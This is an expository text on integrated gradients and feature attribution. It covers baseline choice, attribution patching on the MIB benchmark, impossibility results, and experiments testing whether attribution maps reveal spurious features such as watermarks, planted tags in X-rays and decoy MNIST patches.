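Madsen and colleagues argue for the benefit of the mask baseline and illustrate it with one example, but they do not compare it with other baselines. Their four interpretability metrics measure how well the model represents and uses a set of human-readable concepts, not the benefit of the baseline. Their definition of faithfulness suggests testing the baseline by masking tokens and checking whether the attributions predict how the output changes.

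### Attributing to the parts inside

Many researchers use integrated gradients to find which parts of a language model, rather than which input words, produce a behaviour. The parts are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

The most direct method is to run the model on a second, contrasting prompt, record the activation of one part, and insert it into the run on the original prompt. For example, if the original prompt is "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" in the contrasting prompt makes it "John". The researcher subtracts the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" and measures how much the insertion changes the difference. Each part requires a separate run.

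Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single gradient. If h(x) is a part's activation on the original prompt and h(x′) its activation on the contrasting one, then

score = (h(x) − h(x′)) × ∂F/∂h, with the slope taken at x

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this is integrated gradients with one step. The usual multi-step version replaces the slope with its average over m points on the line between the two prompts' embeddings.

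This version is not complete, because it relies on the activation changing at a constant rate along the line. Suppose x goes from 0 to 1, the activation is h = x² and the output is F = h². The output rises by 1, but the average of ∂F/∂h = 2x² is 2/3, so the score is 2/3. Conductance instead multiplies each slope by the change in activation at that step, which gives the correct total of 1. Arora and colleagues found that the two versions agreed closely in practice.

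On the view that the choice of baseline determines the question being asked, using the contrasting prompt as the baseline means asking why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John". This baseline also makes the path less strange, because the two example prompts differ in a single name and all the other tokens keep their actual embeddings at every point on the line.

Baseline choice can matter more for some parts of a model than for others. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, applied integrated gradients to the attention and MLP parts of each BERT layer and checked whether the combined results matched the attributions for the whole layer. Among the best combinations, switching the MLP baseline changed the mismatch by at most about 0.001, while changes on the attention side changed it by 0.007 to 0.025. Both effects were small, since the mismatch ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the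 test measures only the method's internal consistency. Suzuki and colleagues also list off-distribution points on the straight-line path as a limitation.

### One step or many on the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests how well methods find the parts of a model that matter for a task. It covers twelve combinations of model and task, and the tasks include choosing the right name, doing arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions. The test keeps the highest-ranked parts and replaces the activations of all the others with those from the contrasting prompt. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, and averages this over different numbers of kept parts. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1, because the kept parts alone sometimes produce a stronger preference than the full model.

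The table gives results from Arora and colleagues for attention heads and MLP blocks. The first column is the average over all twelve combinations.

| Version | Average | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Addition, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (attribution patching) | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 5 steps | 0.82 | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.22 |
| 30 steps | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
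| One random point per pair of prompts | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.19 |

Attribution patching was often no better than a random ranking. Five steps helped a lot in some cases and not at all in others, but with ten steps every combination scored at least 0.95. The last row is a form of expected gradients that takes one gradient per pair of prompts, at a random point on the line. It did as well as the ten-step method while using a tenth as many gradients, because the errors average out over many prompts. For rankings of the connections between parts, five steps scored 1.56 and ten scored 1.61.

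On the benchmark's test data, integrated gradients with ten steps even scored about 0.15 higher on average than inserting the contrasting activation into each part in turn. This makes sense because MIB replaces many parts at once, and changing one at a time misses their joint effects. In the fly-vision study, which replaced one type of connection at a time, a single gradient did better.

Arora and colleagues beat integrated gradients on MIB by training a ranking directly on an objective close to what the benchmark measures. Their ranking averaged 2.06 for parts and 6.59 for connections.

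### Path or baseline?

The tests by Liu and colleagues and by Arora and colleagues both keep the baseline fixed and compare the gradient at the actual text with an average along the line. This makes them better evidence about the path than most comparisons on images, where the baseline and path often change together. The results conflict. Adding the points between the baseline and the text made the ranking worse in half of the comparisons when the baseline was zeros, while it raised the average score from 0.46 to 1.30 when the baseline was a contrasting prompt.

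The halfway points are off-distribution in both tests, so being off-distribution is not enough to spoil the result. The size of the gradients at those points, compared with the gradients near real text, probably matters more. A line from zero starts with tiny embeddings, where normalisation can make the gradients very large. A line between two words has no such stretch, because even if their embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, the halfway point has about 70% of their length.

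This explanation is only a guess, because the tests differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues ranked input tokens by unsigned scores for individual passages, while Arora and colleagues ranked internal parts by signed scores averaged over many prompts, which can hide large errors on individual prompts. To separate the effects, someone would have to score the same tokens in the same model with several baselines and, for each baseline, compare using a single gradient with using the gradients along the whole line.

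For now, a contrasting prompt is a safer baseline than zeros for explaining a next-token model. If only a few words are in question, replacing them one at a time and measuring the change in output is safer still, because this does not depend on any points between the baseline and the input.

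## Can the attributions show that a model relies on a confounder?

Integrated gradients can at most help show that a model uses a confounded feature, not that the feature is confounded, because the common cause is a fact about the world rather than the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience* that a network can use a cause of the target, an effect of it or a confounded feature equally well. Someone who knows the subject has to determine which of these a highlighted feature is.

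Even showing that a model uses the feature is difficult with attributions. In general, an attribution guarantees nothing about how the output responds to small changes in a suspicious feature. In the most careful experiment so far, integrated gradients highlighted a watermark almost as strongly when it had been useless in training as when it had predicted the label. Changing the feature and running the model again is more reliable, but someone has to suspect the feature first.

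### What completeness leaves open

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study questions about a model's behavior near an input, such as whether the output changes when a single feature changes slightly. Anyone looking for spurious features, meaning features the model should ignore, has to be able to answer that last question.

Four models with a single feature show the difficulty. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

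| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x − 2 × ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute value of x − 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. The top three models therefore all have an attribution of 1, even though near the input the first model's output rises with the feature, another's falls and the other's stays flat. The last model has an attribution of 0, but near the input it responds to the feature exactly as the first model does.

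The theorem extends this to many features under two assumptions:

1. The question concerns values of the feature within a distance δ of its present value, and the baseline value lies outside that range. If there are many baselines, some of them must lie outside it.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever a model does within the range, the class must also contain models that do the same there and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

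Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as "the output ignores the watermark" and "the output responds to it", using any rule that looks only at the attributions. Specificity is the rule's probability of being right about a model that ignores the watermark, and sensitivity is its probability of being right about a model that responds. Both refer to the worst case, the model on which the rule does worst. For every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity,

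specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing does just as well. Always answering "it responds" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both.

To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues take a model with either behaviour and keep it unchanged within the range. They then change the slope of the straight piece between the range and the baseline until the output at the baseline produces whatever attribution they want. Doing this for each behaviour gives two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attribution must treat both models alike, so any gain in accuracy on one is a loss on the other. For several features, they use models that add up one function per feature, so they can handle each feature separately.

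Changing the path does not help, because the attributions for such additive models do not depend on it. The theorem therefore also applies to methods like Guided Integrated Gradients, even though they violate linearity for other models.

### How often it matters

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that attributions come without a guarantee, not that they are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also considered an average case, using the models F = axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1.

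This statement is not quite right. For n = 2 and a single baseline b, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is a(1 − b²) − (1 − b). Their signs disagree 31% of the time with b = −0.8, 15% with the common baseline of 0, and only 2% with b = 0.8, though b = −0.8 and b = 0.8 both meet the stated condition. So the error rate depends heavily on the baseline even for very simple models. The proof also assumes that the baselines average to zero, which the statement leaves out.

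They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the features with large attributions were the ones that changed the output most. Integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all cases. A baseline of minimum values generally worked better than one of zeros. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data sets, which makes sense because the test used small changes.

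On images, every method performed close to random guessing. But the experiment treated single pixels as features, whereas a watermark consists of hundreds of pixels that appear or disappear together. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using attributions to predict the effect of small changes, but weaker evidence against using them to predict the effect of a visible mark.

### Narrower questions and direct queries

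The theorem does not apply when the question is about the baseline itself. Suppose a radiologist wants to know how much the watermark adds to the score of one particular scan. If the baseline is the same scan without the watermark, the attributions of the watermark's pixels add up to exactly that amount. However, subtracting the model's score for the scan without the watermark from its score for the original gives the same number without any gradients.

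Another reply is to limit how complicated the model can be. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs. They prove that plain gradients are uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are small. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees if the trees can be any depth, but informative if they must be shallow.

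The same idea works for integrated gradients with one feature. In the table above, an attribution of 1 over a distance of 2 means an average slope of 1/2. Suppose we also know that the slope changes by at most 0.4 per unit of x. Points on the path are on average 1 away from the input, so the slope at the input differs from the average by at most 0.4. It is therefore at least 0.1, so the output is rising there. But we usually don't know such a limit for a large network, and the limits that can be proved tend to be too loose to use.

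Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 when the feature changes by 1, and we want to know whether it changes by 0.01 or more as the feature rises by up to 0.05. Running the model at five evenly spaced values is enough, because a bump of that height is too wide to fit between them. For ten features that can vary separately, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that respond, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. But a watermark's pixels do not vary separately, so a user who already suspects the watermark only needs to run the model on images with and without it.

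Sometimes existing data can replace the altered inputs. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by looking for examples in which a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. For instance, if praise usually accompanies a certain director's name, it looks for negative reviews that mention the name and tests whether the classifier calls them positive more often than it does when the name is absent. Such reviews may differ in other ways, so the method then generates altered texts to check the cues that pass this screening. The method needs a list of candidate cues but no attributions.

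### A grey patch that gives away the digit

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data and see whether attributions reveal it. A popular test is decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Ross and colleagues altered in 2017. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes each training image as having a small patch in a random corner, with a shade of grey that corresponds exactly to the digit. In the test images, the shade is unrelated to the digit.

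*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses a version with a patch in each corner. The patches' shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so it runs from white for 0 to dark grey for 9. A network trained on ordinary digits was 98.7% accurate, but one trained with the patches was only 72.5% accurate.

If a network used only the patches, integrated gradients and expected gradients would both attribute the whole difference in output to them, because the dummy axiom gives every other pixel zero and completeness makes the attributions sum to that difference. A network with 72.5% accuracy on random patches must also use the digits, so the attribution is split between patches and digits, and the split depends on the baseline.

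With a black baseline, the patch on a 0 is 255 away from the baseline and the patch on a 9 is only 30 away. If the slopes were the same, the patch on a 0 would get 8.5 times as much credit, and someone looking at nines could miss the problem. Expected gradients treats the two patches alike, because both are 112.5 away from the average shade, which is 142.5 if all digits are equally common. The shades for 4 and 5 are close to the average, but their patches would still get positive credit because the score for each digit has to peak at its own shade. So expected gradients is the better choice for this kind of shortcut.

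Decoy MNIST is an easy case because every image contains the shortcut, well away from the digit. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses integrated gradients to measure the share of attribution that falls on a shortcut in Double MNIST, a similar data set. This share cannot be measured in Colored MNIST, because the same pixels carry both the colour and the shape of the digit.

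### Planted signals in X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, networks estimated bone age from the hand X-rays, and the tag appeared on every training image of a child before puberty.

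To check whether a network used the signal, they added it to images the network had not assigned to the signal's class and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called the network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time. A network counted as normal only if its predictions switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They tested integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Guided Backpropagation, along with two methods that do not produce pixel maps. They compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the integrated gradients results for the tag.

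| Maps compared | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, with the tag's outline | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with the tag's outline | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Spurious and normal network, both on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal network, both on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Bone age was the only task in which the maps resembled the tag much more when the network used it than when the network ignored it. The top row shows that the maps of networks that used the tag resembled it moderately or strongly in two of the three tasks. The second row shows that, on the dog photographs, the maps resembled the tag just as much when the network ignored it. But the test that Adebayo and colleagues used to sort the networks, which was to add the tag and watch the prediction, separated them by at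 least 75 percentage points.

None of the pixel-map methods reliably revealed the model's reliance on the blurred background, even to someone who knew about the blur. Blur changes how much many pixels differ from their neighbours, but a map shows only which pixels get credit.

### When nobody suspects the signal

A user who does not know about the tag may only have images without it. The bottom row of the table covers this case. Adebayo and colleagues argue that high similarity between the two networks' maps on these images would leave the user without a warning, and conclude that the methods fail to reveal unknown signals. For integrated gradients the similarity was weak, but a user usually has only one network and no normal network to compare it with.

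Even if two networks' maps differed, that would be weak evidence that one of them relies on a confounder. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, compared the maps of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. All the networks were accurate, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. This does not violate implementation invariance, because equally accurate networks can be different functions, as the scanner example showed. We would need to compare two networks that both ignore the tag to learn how much of the difference in the table is due to the tag.

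A model can also make a mistake because a signal is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the training data contained a planted patch, and the trained network often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of the input image, could not highlight the missing patch. The study therefore traces predictions back to pixels in the training images, where the patch received more importance the more the network relied on it.

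Integrated gradients has the same problem with a black baseline, because the baseline and the picture both lack the patch. In principle, a baseline that contains the patch would solve this, because the patch's pixels would differ between the two images and its absence could receive attribution. Expected gradients would include such baselines automatically, although averaging over many other baselines might dilute the effect.

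Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who were not told about possible spurious signals did not clearly reject the spurious model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who were told, only the group shown TCAV, which measures how much a network responds to concepts that the user chooses, such as stripes, clearly rejected it. The study used SmoothGrad rather than integrated gradients, but both produce pixel maps, so people would probably have similar trouble with integrated gradients.

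### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues asked whether attribution maps highlight a watermark because the network relies on it or because it stands out. The question goes back to Lapuschkin and colleagues, who noticed a photographer's watermark in the attribution maps of a network that recognised horses. The watermark was much more common on horse pictures. The map might have highlighted it even if the network had not relied on it, though people have cited the case ever since as proof that attributions reveal shortcuts.

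To find out, Clark and colleagues took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets:

- In the confounded set, a pale, translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures.
- In the balanced set, it was on half of the pictures of each animal.
- In the third set there were no watermarks.

For each set, they trained 25 small image networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the networks' AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

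| Training set | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures clearly used the watermark, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs. The networks trained on balanced pictures did equally well on all three test sets.

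Clark and colleagues then computed attributions for 1,440 test pictures, each with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means that pixels in this area got, on average, twice as much attribution as pixels in the whole picture. The next table gives the ratios for integrated gradients, averaged over cats and dogs. It also includes an edge detector and the picture's brightness, neither of which uses a network.

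| Map | Watermark present | Watermark absent |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, confounded training | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| Integrated gradients, balanced training | 1.68 | 1.04 |
| Integrated gradients, no watermarks in training | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| Edge detector | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| Brightness | 1.40 | 0.98 |

The watermark received high attribution whenever it was present, and the highest came from networks trained without watermarks. Across all the maps, the watermark's presence explained 64% of the variation in relative importance, while whether the training had been confounded or balanced explained 2%. Results were similar for the four other attribution methods tested and for watermarks in random positions.

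Clark and colleagues conclude from this that attributions mainly reflect how much a feature stands out, largely independently of the model. They rule out suppression as the main explanation, because the attributions highlighted the watermark most in networks that had never had to cancel it out.

### The same pictures with the colours reversed

These experiments used 0 for black and 1 for white. Clark and colleagues repeated them with the values swapped. The pictures contained the same information and the new networks were about as accurate, but the result for integrated gradients reversed. For networks trained on confounded or balanced pictures, the watermarked area now got less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Networks trained without watermarks showed no visible difference.

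They take this as a sign that the method responds to raw pixel values. The zero baseline gives a more specific explanation. They ran integrated gradients with Captum's default settings, which use an all-zero baseline. This baseline was a black picture in the first experiment and a white one in the second.

The watermark brightens the picture by multiplying each pixel's distance from white by a number between 0.2 and 0.4. If that number is 0.3, a fairly dark pixel with a brightness of 0.3 has its distance from white reduced from 0.7 to 0.21, so its brightness rises to 0.79.

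| Baseline | Distance without watermark | Distance with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| White | 0.70 | 0.21 |

If the slopes stayed the same, the watermark would multiply the pixel's attribution by 2.6 with the black baseline and by 0.3 with the white one. This is a milder form of the blind spot that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes.

Integrated gradients satisfies affine scale invariance, so the attributions would have stayed the same if the baseline had been converted along with the model and the pictures. But the baseline was left at zero, which now represented the opposite colour. The reversal therefore shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline, not that the method ignores the network.

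The watermark was always in the same place, so its absence was as good a clue as its presence. Clark and colleagues therefore expected networks that relied on it to highlight this area in pictures without watermarks too, but the value was only 1.11. The black baseline explains this result as well, because it has no watermark either, so comparing these pictures with it can't show the effect of the watermark's absence.

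### How much depends on these choices

The use of absolute values also matters. Suppose two pixels of the watermark have attributions of 0.3 and 0.3 in one network, and 0.3 and −0.3 in another. The watermark raises the first network's score by 0.6 and leaves the second's unchanged, but the absolute values add up to 0.6 in both. A network trained on confounded pictures should tend to resemble the first, because the watermark pushes its score towards "dog". A network that has learned to cancel out the watermark could resemble the second. Signed totals might have distinguished these two kinds of network.

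The 2% can also make the effect of training look too small, because it is a share of all the variation, including the large difference between pictures with and without a watermark. In the comparison of confounded with balanced training, the presence of the watermark accounts for 70% of the variation, so the training accounts for about 7% of the rest. The difference between 1.85 and 1.68 is in the expected direction and far too large to be due to chance. Attributions therefore carry some information about the training, but too little to tell from a single map how a model was trained.

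The high value for networks trained without watermarks isn't necessarily an error either. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced pictures and to 0.85 on confounded ones. The watermark must have affected their scores, and it seems to have pushed them towards "cat", since otherwise the confounded pictures should not have been the hardest. These networks responded to the watermark without having learned a shortcut, so an attribution that describes only the model should assign importance to the watermark.

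Clark and colleagues could have run a better test, because they had every test picture with and without the watermark. If the version without the watermark were the baseline, the attributions would sum to the watermark's exact effect on the score. Their relative measure would be useless with this baseline, because all the attribution would fall on the watermark's 1,983 pixels and the measure would be about 8.3 for every network that responded to the watermark at all. The signed total would be the measure to use.

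All this limits the claim that attributions are largely independent of the model, at least for integrated gradients. It does less to justify how people use the method. Many users accept the default baseline and look at absolute values, a common practice that Clark and colleagues deliberately tested. For these users, a bright watermark in a map is very weak evidence that the network learned a shortcut. The study used only small networks of one type, so the size of the effect may differ in others.

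### Light and dark pictures

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each group and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on confounded pictures had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 on balanced ones, so they relied heavily on lightness.

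For these networks, darkness was as good a clue to an animal as brightness was to a vehicle. Yet integrated gradients gave lightness a larger share of the attribution in light pictures and a smaller share in dark ones, regardless of what the networks had learned. The zero baseline can explain this too. The average lightness was about 1/3 in dark pictures and 2/3 in light ones, so light pictures were twice as far from a baseline of 0. A baseline of 1/2, the normal lightness, would be equally far from both. No such baseline was tested, so it is unclear how much of the problem would remain.

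### Comparing many pictures and several networks

Comparing attributions over a whole data set may reveal more than a single map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attributions and uses a statistical test to compare the rankings of three networks across the data set. *Feature salience* shows why this could work, since the small difference between confounded and balanced training was very reliable over 1,440 pictures.

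*Hide and Seek* (2026) instead varies the strength of the shortcut, training networks with it present in 0% to 100% of cases. It attributes predictions to concepts that people can name rather than to pixels. Its attributions tracked the networks' growing reliance on the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image datasets. Three versions of a competing method did not track it consistently.

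Both approaches need networks that rely on the shortcut to different degrees. Researchers can train these if they suspect the shortcut or have data from a hospital where it is absent. A hospital that buys a single finished network usually has neither the suspicion nor the data.

### Three kinds of failure

People often say "the explanation looks wrong" when an attribution map highlights a hospital's scanner mark. This can mean three different things, each of which needs a different remedy.

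**The model learned a confounded feature.** In this case, the attribution correctly shows a fault in the network. To check, we can replace the mark with ordinary background and see whether the score changes, then test the network on scans where the mark is no longer correlated with the disease. If its accuracy falls, as it did from 0.92 to 0.79 with the watermarks, the network needs better training data, because changing the attribution method would only hide the fault. The chemistry study found this kind of fault by altering molecules.

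An attribution can misreport the model because the integration uses too few steps or the model's output has a kink along the path. More often, the calculation is correct but the baseline sets up the wrong comparison. With a white baseline, a bright watermark gets little credit even if the network relies on it, because its pixels are already close to the baseline. If replacing the watermark changes the score a lot but the map barely shows it, the user should try a baseline that differs from the scan at the watermark rather than retrain the network, which would not help.

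**The reader misreads the attribution.** The network may be sound and the numbers correct, but the reader may take a zero to mean that the network ignores the feature, take an absolute value for a push towards the diagnosis, or assume that a feature with credit must be linked with the disease. Haufe and colleagues show that this last assumption is false for suppressors. People who know where the credit falls may also think they know why. *Signal or noise?* describes a map that highlights the T-wave, a part of the heartbeat in an electrocardiogram. The network may be responding to the wave's height, its shape or the time since an earlier part of the beat, and the map looks the same in all three cases. A cardiologist could find out which it is by changing one of these properties in the recording, keeping the others fixed, and running the network again.
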